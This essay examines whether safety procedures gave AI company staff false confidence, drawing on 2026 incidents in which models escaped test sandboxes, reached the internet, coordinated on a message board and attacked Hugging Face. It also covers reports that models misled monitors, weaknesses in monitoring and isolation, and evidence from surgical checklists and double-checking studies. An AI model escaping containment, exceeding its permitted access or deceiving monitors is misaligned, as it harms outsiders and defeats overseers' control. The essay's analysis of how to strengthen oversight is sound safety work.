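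| Unexpected model behaviour | Staff had tested the isolation against strong attacks, and earlier models had given no sign of what was coming |

A configuration error left Anthropic's connection open, but it does not explain why nobody noticed while at least four models used the connection, the first of them in January. Anthropic says that validating the connections before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Misplaced confidence is a more plausible explanation for the delay, because people who are sure that a connection is closed have little reason to test it.

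The staff may also never have thought about the connection. Anthropic points out that a test range containing only fictional companies can seem low-risk. Someone who never considers a danger can act just like someone who has considered it and feels certain, but a procedure has reassured only the second person. Others may have had good reason to trust Irregular, in which case their confidence was reasonable even though nobody in the chain had checked.

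None of Anthropic's posts mentions managers overruling a warning about the open connection. But by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about them as false alarms. These reviewers may have sincerely trusted the environments or may have wanted to get through the queue, and their decisions would look the same in the records either way.

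OpenAI had clear warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the technical report shows that the company missed several and failed to act on them. But decision-makers can't overrule a warning they haven't received and understood, and OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or how significant the communication between agents was. One team had seen the board in late May, and on-call staff had identified it on 27 June.

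OpenAI does not say that a deadline influenced any of these decisions. Restarting the tests a day after rebuilding the service could suggest haste, but staff may also have believed their repairs were enough.

That restart is the closest example from either company of the argument's second premise, that completing a procedure raises confidence. OpenAI approved new tests after staff had removed shared passwords, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service. Agents reached the internet again a few minutes after midnight Universal Time on 8 July. The repairs had closed the routes that staff knew about. To find others, someone would have had to try to break out, and OpenAI does not mention such an attempt in its account of those days.

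Finding the first flaw should in fact have made staff less confident in the rest of the service. Suppose they had thought there was a 10% chance that the service was fragile, with agents having an 80% chance of finding a serious flaw in any given month. If it was robust, the chance was 5%. The overall chance of a serious flaw appearing in the first month was then 12.5%:

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125

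Once the agents had found one, Bayes' rule gives a 64% chance that the service was fragile (0.08 ÷ 0.125). If staff repaired only that flaw, the chance of another in the following month was 53%:

0.64 × 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.53

The numbers are invented, and a thorough rebuild would lower the last one. But staff would still be wrong to feel as safe after the repair as they had before the takeover.

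The fourth explanation is plausible for the scale of the attack. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and the agents used previously unknown software flaws. One of the outside investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. However, agents had already messaged one another and reached the internet without permission in May, so neither behaviour was new in July.

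Surprise also does not rule out overconfidence. Companies run these tests because they do not know what a new model can do, as Anthropic acknowledges. Staff who do not know how capable an attacker is should not be nearly certain that a barrier will stop it, especially if they have only seen the barrier stop weaker models.

Anthropic's models needed no new skill to reach the internet, because the connection was open. The company's audits before release had not revealed how far the models would go once online. Removing the false statement about internet access may not prevent such behaviour. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that had published the malicious package, had taken unauthorised actions in a test where it was deliberately given internet access.

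Based on the published evidence, a configuration error most likely opened the connection in Anthropic's incidents, and it stayed open because staff trusted the isolation without checking it. At OpenAI, unexpected behaviour explains the May events better than the July ones, which seem to be best explained by poor communication and too much faith in the repairs, though haste may have contributed. None of the reports includes a staff estimate, made beforehand, of how likely the isolation was to hold, so nobody can calculate how overconfident staff were.

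According to The Decoder's summary, the questions METR has proposed for future investigations of this kind cover the models, the safeguards in place, the training that led to the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. To tell the four explanations apart, investigators would also have to ask staff what they believed, who they thought had checked the isolation and whether they felt able to stop a test. METR could ask these questions at Anthropic, which has agreed to an investigation of at least eight weeks and will let employees share confidential information.

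### The hindsight objection

People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know how it turned out. OpenAI makes this point about its own case, writing that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The objection is strongest for the alert on 27 June. A monitoring tool had detected something scanning the research network for ways into other machines, which is roughly what staff would expect during a test of hacking skills. It may have been sensible to let the test continue if the tool raised dozens of similar alerts every month and all the others were harmless, but OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts there were.

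But the on-call staff had also discovered that agents were using a software service to send messages, which was not part of the exercise. By 5 July their colleagues knew that agents had taken administrator control of that service. Staff could have seen from this that the isolation had already failed once, even without knowing about the later attack on Hugging Face.

Before the first run, someone at Anthropic could have tried to load an outside web page from the test machine. This check did not require staff to predict anything unusual about AI. It does seem more obvious now than it would have in January, when staff had many other risks to consider and no known incident had drawn their attention to this one.

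An investigator could reduce hindsight bias by showing experienced responders a set of alerts from June, most of them harmless, without telling them what happened next. If most of the responders would have let the ExploitGym test continue, the on-call decision was probably reasonable given what staff knew. Criticism of that decision would be hard to dismiss as hindsight if most of them would have stopped the test.

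### The tests that stayed contained

The incidents alone don't show how well calibrated staff were, because that also depends on how many tests stayed isolated. Suppose a company's staff were 98% sure that any one test environment was sealed, and four turned out to be open. Their confidence would be perfectly calibrated if the company had used 200 environments, but far too high if it had used only ten.

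Anthropic would have to count the environments that its staff had believed were sealed, and report how many were not. The 141,006 runs do not supply this count. Anthropic chose them because the models could have reached the internet, so they are not a sample of all its tests. Many runs can also share one environment, so a single wrong setting exposes all of them. And a model may solve its exercise without trying to use the internet, leaving no sign that the connection was open.

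The number of agents at OpenAI also doesn't show how well the isolation worked, because they all used the same service. If the company launched 20,000, for example, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of them, but the other 94% are not thousands of separate successes for the isolation. The barrier between the agents and the internet had failed, whether or not each agent took advantage of the failure.

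After the July incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models. It found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, but it did find various wrong settings that models had used without compromising anything outside. These near misses show that configuration errors were more common than the four incidents suggest, though many did no harm to outsiders.

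Sharing a contractor also makes developers' safety records less independent. Anthropic, Meta and Google used the same one, so a single misunderstanding about who closes a connection could affect all three. A developer with no known incident could count its record as separate evidence that the contractor's environments were safe only if somebody had examined them.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under practices that it asked every organisation running such tests to follow. One is that, before an evaluation begins, testers should have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision and without internet access. This adds an outcome check because it tests the isolation directly against the model being evaluated. A short test can still miss an escape that takes thousands of runs to appear, so Anthropic recommends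 testing at length.

Testers should also verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation by trying to reach an outside address, which will show whether the connection is closed. Signing a form that says it is closed would only give Anthropic another untested label, like the one in its old instructions.

Some of the other practices remove causes of the incidents but do not check outcomes. Testers should confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the exercise. They should also tell the model what it may attack, and phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. Then, if testers are wrong about whether the model has internet access, they have not told it anything false, though the limit still depends on the model obeying it.

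The outside organisations' commitment to these practices is itself a procedure. If Anthropic only collects these commitments, it will again rely on its partners' word about their own environments. It said in July that it would do more rigorous assurance work with these companies, which could include testing their sandboxes itself.

OpenAI is building several independent layers of isolation so that one unknown flaw is no longer enough to let an agent out. It is adding automated probes that regularly test its controls, and it plans to have its own models search continually for weaknesses. These tests are outcome checks too, provided that the models used for testing are about as capable as the ones the sandbox has to contain, because an older model could easily miss a flaw that its successor finds.

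OpenAI's new rules also expect responders to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. In June the test continued while its significance was still unclear. The rule adds procedure, but it makes stopping a test depend less on how worried the responders feel. OpenAI is also setting out which incidents staff must report, which teams they must report them to, and who can order a pause. Such requirements might have brought the message board to the leaders' attention in July.

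Both companies have added monitoring that can alert people during a test, and Anthropic's can also block an action and end the task. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. These results are encouraging, but both companies tested their monitors on events they already understood, and OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Detection rates may be lower for attacks that look different. Planted faults, such as harmless openings in some test environments, would give a fairer measure.

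## What staff at AI companies believe about their own procedures

Outsiders have no staff forecasts from before the isolation failed, so they have to judge how confident people at AI companies are from interviews, resignation statements, a petition, anonymous remarks to reporters and a few small surveys. Most of the people in these sources sound doubtful. Their doubts count against the argument's fourth premise, that staff do not correct for weak procedures, only if the doubts are about the procedures and are common among staff.

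### What practitioners tell researchers

Practitioners fear that responsible AI work, including documentation, is becoming a box-ticking exercise. Deng and colleagues also found reports that it was unclear who was responsible for the documents and that the documents were hard to maintain while models changed quickly. An engineer who knew about these problems would probably give a model card less weight than an engineer who knew only that the card existed.

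But a developer can complain that reviews across the industry are box-ticking and still be 99% sure that her own team's model is sound. To find out how confident she is, an interviewer would have to name the model and ask her for the probability that it is sound.

In two 2024 surveys, one by Akbar and colleagues and one by Bughin, practitioners broadly agreed that their companies had responsible AI policies but widely acknowledged that such policies were hard to put into practice. This suggests that many of them did not take a policy's existence as proof that it worked. Practitioners also say they have become more aware of fairness and transparency over the years, but Deng and colleagues found that this awareness did not necessarily make them more knowledgeable. People who know that fairness matters but not how to test for it may be easily reassured by a test they cannot judge.

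The studies' methods help explain why they provide so little evidence about confidence. Most of the 161 studies used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops in 26, and some studies used more than one method. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and ask them about it. Only two ran controlled experiments, the kind of study that could show whether the label "passed review" raises confidence.

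The participants were also mostly from Western countries. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Several studies of Asian practitioners found that many practitioners were enthusiastic about technical progress and played down responsible AI. The doubts that interviewers recorded in the United States and Europe may therefore be less common elsewhere.

### Resignations

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's frontier safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. After three and a half years at the company, he resigned and explained his reasons in an essay for The Atlantic.

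In his essay, Robinson comes close to accusing his colleagues of overconfidence. He wrote that the moment required a humility that did not come naturally to people who had succeeded through "extreme confidence", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He thinks such a culture leads to an approach to safety that starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

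However, Robinson attributes this confidence to past success rather than to completed procedures. He criticises OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems emerge. A manager who believes in this approach may accept that tests before release miss many faults, but trust the company to repair them in time. If that trust is unwarranted, stricter reviews before release would not necessarily correct it.

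OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. A spokesperson added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company has done both, so its leaders do not always accept a reassuring result. But OpenAI did not say how sure they are of the models they release.

Other departing staff have complained that their companies gave safety too little weight. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, wrote when he left in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and left in February 2026, said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

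Neither man says that procedures reassured people too much. Leike alleged instead that managers neglected safety processes in order to release products. The New York Times similarly reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored two employees' warnings about its monitoring. If the report is accurate, those two employees were not overconfident about the monitoring. Whoever ignored them may have trusted it too much, or may have shared their doubts but had other priorities.

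### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support international work on technical methods and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control* points out.

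akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list of signatories that day. It had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and OpenAI's head of safety had all signed. The number of signatures soon reached 1,224, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

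The signatories evidently think that the world lacks tools it may soon need. That belief is about future systems and governments, so they could hold it and still completely trust their company's current release reviews. Some may trust their own company's procedures but distrust those of its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that progress may soon have to slow, but that a company would lose too much by slowing down alone. An employee could sign for that reason and have no doubts about her own company's tests.

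An employer's attitude may also affect who signs. Nearly half the signatures came from Anthropic, whose chief executive was among the first names on the list. Google's 191 signatories are about one in a thousand of its 185,000 employees, although most Google employees do not build advanced AI models. It takes little courage for employees to sign a letter that their chief executive has signed, and refusing may even feel awkward. Yet 267 people, or 24%, signed anonymously, so some apparently still saw a risk in giving their names.

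Signatories also differed in how much they could know about safety procedures. The list includes people who lead model-testing teams, a recruiter and several people in sales. A safety researcher may have signed based on what she had seen in tests, and a recruiter based on what her colleagues had told her.

### Anonymous warnings in November

On 24 November, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, the staff said that some models had concealed how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that the models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to control in tests.

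One researcher addressed the procedures much more directly than the letter does. The researcher told Axios that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many of the methods used so far would then "sort of go out the window", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*. This researcher clearly does not assume that a monitored model is safe. But the remark is about what would happen if companies kept making models much smarter, not about how well the methods work on the models that customers use now.

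Some staff thought the problems could still be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The report doesn't show whether the first group was too confident or the second too pessimistic, because it includes no forecasts that later events could confirm or refute.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. In these replies, the companies conceded part of what the staff said. Neither publicly claimed that its existing procedures were sufficient for its newest models.

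The commentator Andrew Curran wrote that people he knew at the AI labs began to change their attitudes in June, as internal tests showed that models were becoming more capable and persistent. If he is right, some staff lowered their confidence before the July incidents became public, which would be evidence that they do correct their beliefs. However, nobody has independently confirmed his account.

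### Who speaks and who stays silent

Staff who resign in protest or talk to reporters are not a representative sample, so their views cannot show how common doubt is. Suppose 200 of a company's 2,000 employees distrust its safety procedures. If 20 of them talk to a reporter and only two of the other 1,800 employees do, 91% of the reporter's sources distrust the procedures, compared with 10% of the staff.

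If half the employees were doubters and the same proportion of each group spoke, she would hear from 100 doubters and one other person, so her sources would again be almost unanimous. The larger number of sources would suggest wider doubt only if she knew how willing each group was to talk, which she cannot measure.

Staff can also hide their doubts for fear of punishment. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, according to Semafor's *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns* (2024). Mint reports that OpenAI has also recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Even if the dismissals were justified, they might make cautious colleagues less willing to talk, so a reporter could hear few complaints at a company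 where many people have them.

Resignations also change the mix of views among those who remain. If 50 of the 200 doubters in the example left and nobody replaced them, the share of doubters would fall from 10% to 7.7% without anyone changing their mind, and staff would look more confident in a survey the following month. Companies' official replies have the opposite bias from resignation essays, because a spokesperson's job is to present the employer favourably.

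The accounts of Robinson and the researcher who spoke to Axios show that not all staff trust their companies' procedures, but they don't show whether most staff do, or whether the people who approve releases do. An employee with direct access can also report that a particular monitor failed, and others can check that report even if her opinions are unusual.

### Surveys and misjudged productivity

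Anthropic sometimes surveys its own staff when it assesses a new model. For Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group of organisations in April 2026, it asked 18 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. According to the model's system card, one thought it already could. Four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up conversation would lower these numbers, as had happened with an earlier model, but did not hold one.

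The survey was about what the model could do, not how well the company's safeguards worked, so it is only indirect evidence about confidence in procedures. It is relevant partly because such a survey is itself a procedure, and its result can help reassure managers that a model has not crossed a threshold that would require stronger safeguards. With 18 respondents, a few misunderstandings could change the result considerably.

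Follow-up conversations can correct misunderstandings, but they can also bias the results if interviewers question only the people who gave alarming answers. Some of those people may withdraw their answers, while nobody who gave a reassuring answer has a chance to reconsider, so the number of alarming answers can fall but not rise. Interviewers could avoid this by questioning everyone, or a random selection, and by publishing the answers from before and after the conversation.

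A trial that METR ran in 2025 provides better evidence of misplaced confidence, although it concerned speed, not safety. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. Beforehand, the developers expected the tools to reduce their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed the tools had reduced it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

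These developers' estimates became only slightly more accurate after they had used the tools themselves, because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. Similarly, the engineer doesn't see how the applicants her tool rejects would have done if they had been accepted.

The tools have improved since, and METR's later data, published in February 2026, suggested a speed-up. METR considered the new estimate unreliable because many developers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. The original finding is therefore not a measure of how useful AI tools are now. It also has limited bearing on safety procedures. People may overrate how much time a tool saves them because they enjoy using it, which is unlikely to apply to safety forms, since few people enjoy filling them in.

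### Distance from the procedure

Robinson wrote the safety reports, and some of the staff who spoke to Axios had seen the tests of unreleased models. According to Tom's Hardware, the employees in the November report also felt that executives had become "out of touch" with how severe the risks were. This suggests the hypothesis that people far from a procedure trust it more than the people who run it, because an engineer who sees only the label doesn't know which cases the tester had no time to examine.

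The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a similar pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of missile guidance. He proposed that uncertainty is high among the people who produce technical knowledge and among outsiders who oppose the technology. It is lower among people who are committed to the technology but do not produce the knowledge, and he called this low point the "certainty trough". In an AI company, a product manager who relies on safety evaluations but has never run one would be the most likely to fall in the trough.

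The available evidence does not test this hypothesis well. Employees' opinions of their executives do not measure what the executives believe, and several executives signed the July letter. Executives may also approve a risky release because it is profitable, even if they are as worried as the testers, so commercial interest could lead to the same decision as distance from the tests.

People who run a procedure can also trust it too much. They chose its methods, may have built their careers on it and may resent criticism of it. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case treated it as a record of what everyone already believed, that the aircraft was safe. Testers probably have more reason than engineers to doubt a procedure if they often see their own mistakes, but they may have no more reason if they never learn what they missed.

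### A direct test

A company could run an experiment to find out whether its procedures make staff too confident. Researchers would randomly vary what they tell staff about a procedure, ask staff to estimate the probability of specific outcomes, and later compare those estimates with independent checks of the outcomes.

Researchers would begin with a list of claims that someone can check within a few weeks, such as that the hiring tool shortlists qualified men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other, or that a test environment has no route to the internet. The claims have to be this precise because participants could interpret "the model is safe" differently.

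All the systems in the experiment would have passed review. One group of staff would read a description of each system, and a second group would read the same description with the label "passed review". A third group would read the description and label, and would also learn what the reviewers examined and what share of planted faults they caught. Everything the participants read would be true. The company could run the experiment a few weeks before release, so that nobody had to make a real decision without relevant information.

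Suppose the second group is 95% confident in each of 40 claims, and an independent team finds that 32 of them are true. The group was right 80% of the time, so it was overconfident by 15 percentage points. It should have expected about two false claims, but there were eight. If the claims were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, eight or more would be false in only about one in 1,400 such experiments.

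One faulty sandbox could make several claims false at once, so researchers should choose systems that share as few components as possible, or count claims about a shared component together.

This result would show that the second group was overconfident, but not that the label caused it. To show that, the researchers also need the first group's answers and the share of such claims that are true before review. They could estimate that share by checking some systems regardless of whether they passed. In the table, 70% of claims are true before review, and 80% are true of systems that pass.

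| Average confidence without the label | Average confidence with the label | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Staff were already too confident, and the label made no difference |
| 70% | 95% | Staff gave the label too much weight |
| 70% | 80% | Staff gave the label the right weight |
| 70% | 70% | Staff ignored a useful review |

Only the result in the second row would support the argument that procedures make staff too confident. The result in the first row would fit Robinson's account, in which the confidence comes from the company's culture. If the third group's average were close to 80% while the second group's was 95%, the company could reduce overconfidence with little effort by publishing each review's scope and detection rate beside its label.

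Staff might not answer honestly if their managers could see their answers. The researchers should keep the answers confidential and could pay a small reward based on a scoring rule, such as the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better, and people can expect their best score when they state what they believe. In the example with 40 claims, someone who said 95% each time would average 0.18, while someone who said 80% each time would average 0.16.

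If participants' average confidence typically varied by about 15 points from person to person, the experiment would need only 36 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Participants should not discuss the systems with one another, since a colleague might mention that a system had passed. The team that checks the outcomes should not know what anyone predicted.

The same experiment could test the hypothesis about distance. The company could choose engineers at random to sit in on several reviews, then ask them and their colleagues how confident they are in other systems that passed the same kind of review. If distance creates trust, the engineers who sat in should be less confident than those who had only seen the label. Comparing testers with executives would not be enough, because they also differ in expertise, pay and responsibility.

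## When procedures improve results and when they replace checking

Even if such an experiment found that staff trusted the label "passed review" too much, the company might still be much better off with its reviews than without them. Some procedures work well enough to justify considerable confidence. The strongest evidence for this comes from surgery, where researchers have counted deaths and complications as well as completed forms.

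### Surgical checklists

In 2008, the World Health Organization introduced a checklist of 19 items for operating teams to confirm aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. For example, team members introduce themselves, confirm which operation they are about to perform, and count the sponges and needles at the end.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

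From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

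Ontario's patients had less to gain because about 61% had outpatient surgery, compared with 10% in the earlier study. Haynes and colleagues found that deaths at the four hospitals in richer countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. The Ontario data are compatible with a modest benefit but not with a halving of deaths, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher.

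Ontario's teams may also have used the checklist badly or not at all. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health thought the checklist probably failed because it "was not actually used", according to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but these figures were self-reported. Ontario required no formal team training, whereas Haynes and colleagues visited every hospital in their study and told its local investigator where practice fell short. Leape also thought three months was too short for an effect to appear.

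Urbach and colleagues replied to such criticism in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), noting that few critics had considered a simpler explanation, that the checklist did not work. Researchers who compare results before and after a checklist is introduced can credit it with improvements that had other causes. Staff may also work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect).

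The figures from the eight hospitals give some support to these doubts. Haynes and colleagues recorded whether staff took six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital, staff took all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, the share of patients who received all six fell from 67% to 64%, but complications also fell, from 7.5% to 5.5%. Better teamwork might explain this, but so might extra attention or chance.

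A randomised trial by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, gives better evidence. Five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist one after another, in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where the team used all three parts of the checklist. This comparison could overstate the benefit, because teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are at higher risk. But complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points when Haugen and colleagues counted every operation after the checklist's introduction.

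| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after, eight hospitals | Before and after, 101 hospitals | Random order of introduction, two hospitals |
| Operations | 7,688 | 215,711 | 5,295 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |
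| Use of the checklist | Not measured directly | At least 98%, according to the hospitals | All three parts in 73% of operations |

The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. It had only five groups to put in random order, and orthopaedic operations rose from a third of cases before the checklist to over half after it. The benefit remained after Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this change. Together, the studies suggest that the checklist can prevent complications when teams use it properly. Its effect on deaths is less certain, and an official requirement to report its use does not guarantee either benefit.

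### Ticked boxes and spoken checks

In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Copenhagen researchers Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the electronic records of the hospital's 28-item checklist. Staff had marked 89% of items as complete, but had said only 47% aloud at the right time. The check just before the incision typically took about 40 seconds.

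A nurse may have checked some items silently, so the patient may have been safer than it appears on the video. The study also covered only one operating room. However, the staff had agreed to be filmed, so they may have been more careful than usual. Like the engineer with her label, someone who knew only the records could not have discovered the gap.

None of these studies asked hospital managers how confident they were. Urbach and colleagues describe near-universal enthusiasm for checklists among hospital executives, clinical leaders and officials, but they also mention sceptics who doubted from the start that a checklist could halve deaths. Earlier research had suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. The checklist may have done some good in Ontario, but anyone who expected near-perfect compliance there to halve surgical deaths was too confident.

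### Answering for the process or the result

A company can hold its reviewers responsible for how they reach a decision (process accountability) or for how the decision turns out (outcome accountability). The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues have tested how each affects judgement.

In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987), Tetlock and Kim asked students to read strangers' answers to some items of a personality test and predict their answers to the other items. Students who learned before reading that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate than the other students, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Students who learned this only after reading did not benefit in the same way, probably because they had already formed an impression and could only defend it.

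Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people think most carefully when they expect to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose opinion they do not know. Being held accountable only for results often made people's judgement worse in short laboratory tasks. If a reviewer at an AI company knows that her manager wants the release to go ahead, having to justify her decision may only make her better at defending approval.

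*Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017) reports a longer experiment with different results. Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their accuracy, the quality of their reasoning, or both. Forecasters accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters accountable for both got some of the benefits of each.

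The tournament's measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which depends on both calibration and how well people distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, so the result does not reflect calibration alone. The most plausible reason it differs from the laboratory results is that tournament forecasters learned how events turned out and could adjust, while people who made a single set of predictions could not.

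Release reviewers are often like the laboratory participants in that they seldom learn which of the systems they passed were faulty. A company that punished them only when a fault caused a scandal would mostly be punishing bad luck. Outcome accountability becomes useful once somebody checks outcomes regularly. Process accountability can help before then, but in these experiments it required participants to explain their reasoning to another person, which ticking a box does not.

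### When one check weakens another

A procedure can also do harm by replacing other checks. If two people examine the same thing, each may take less care because they expect the other to catch any mistake. Researchers can test this in hospitals, many of which require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them.

*Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little good evidence to say whether double-checking reduced errors. *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) covers about 300 nurses who were observed giving more than 5,000 doses at an Australian children's hospital. When the rules required a double check, nurses nearly always did one, but the double-checked doses were no less likely to contain an error than the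 few that were not double-checked.

Only about 1% of the required checks were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse told the second what to expect, for example by reading out the dose she had calculated, so the second could easily repeat the first one's mistake. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to. This might be because voluntary checks are more careful, or because more careful nurses volunteer.

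A simulation gives stronger evidence that a second person can help. Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, planted two errors in a task for emergency nurses. All the pairs who double-checked noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug, compared with about half of the nurses who worked alone. Only about a third of the pairs noticed a wrongly calculated dose, though that was more than the one in ten nurses who noticed it alone. The nurses may have been more alert in the simulation than they would be on a busy ward.

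These studies compare errors with and without a second check, but do not show whether the first nurse became less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding safeguards can make people less careful. He was considering proposals to post more guards at nuclear sites. Each guard might leave the work to the others, and any new guard might help a thief. Managers who feel better protected may also take greater risks. One of Sagan's examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in unusually cold weather in 1986 partly because a second rubber seal was supposed to hold if the first failed.

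Sagan's cases show that extra safeguards can backfire, but they don't show how often. Many safeguards plainly help. For example, an airliner can land safely on one engine if the other fails. Sagan's argument applies best where the safeguards are people who know about one another, because people, unlike engines, can become less careful when they know they have a backup.

Evidence from everyday precautions is mixed on whether taking one makes people less careful about others. In *False Sense of Security* (2018), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman describes a survey of healthcare workers who had caught a flu-like illness. Of those who had received a flu vaccine, 45% went to work while ill, compared with 29% of the unvaccinated. Some vaccinated workers may have assumed that they could not have flu, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how hard it was to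 find cover. Sandman adds that many studies find the opposite, with people who take one precaution more likely to take others.

Companies can also replace a check deliberately. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed safety work on a new subsystem of its 737 MAX-8. The company argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the subsystem differed in important ways on the new plane. A series of fatal accidents followed. An AI company could make a similar mistake by accepting a review of last year's model in place of a review of this year's. Its managers might do this mainly to save time, even if they were not overconfident.

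The evidence that procedures replace checking is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the evidence that second checks often share the first one's errors. A company that adds a reviewer should still measure whether the first reviewer's detection rate falls. If one reviewer working alone catches 60% of serious faults, two independent reviewers would together catch 84%. But if each checked less carefully and caught only 35%, together they would catch 58%, slightly less than the original reviewer caught alone.

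### What makes a procedure trustworthy

Comparing these cases suggests four conditions under which people can rely on a procedure, although no study has varied all four separately.

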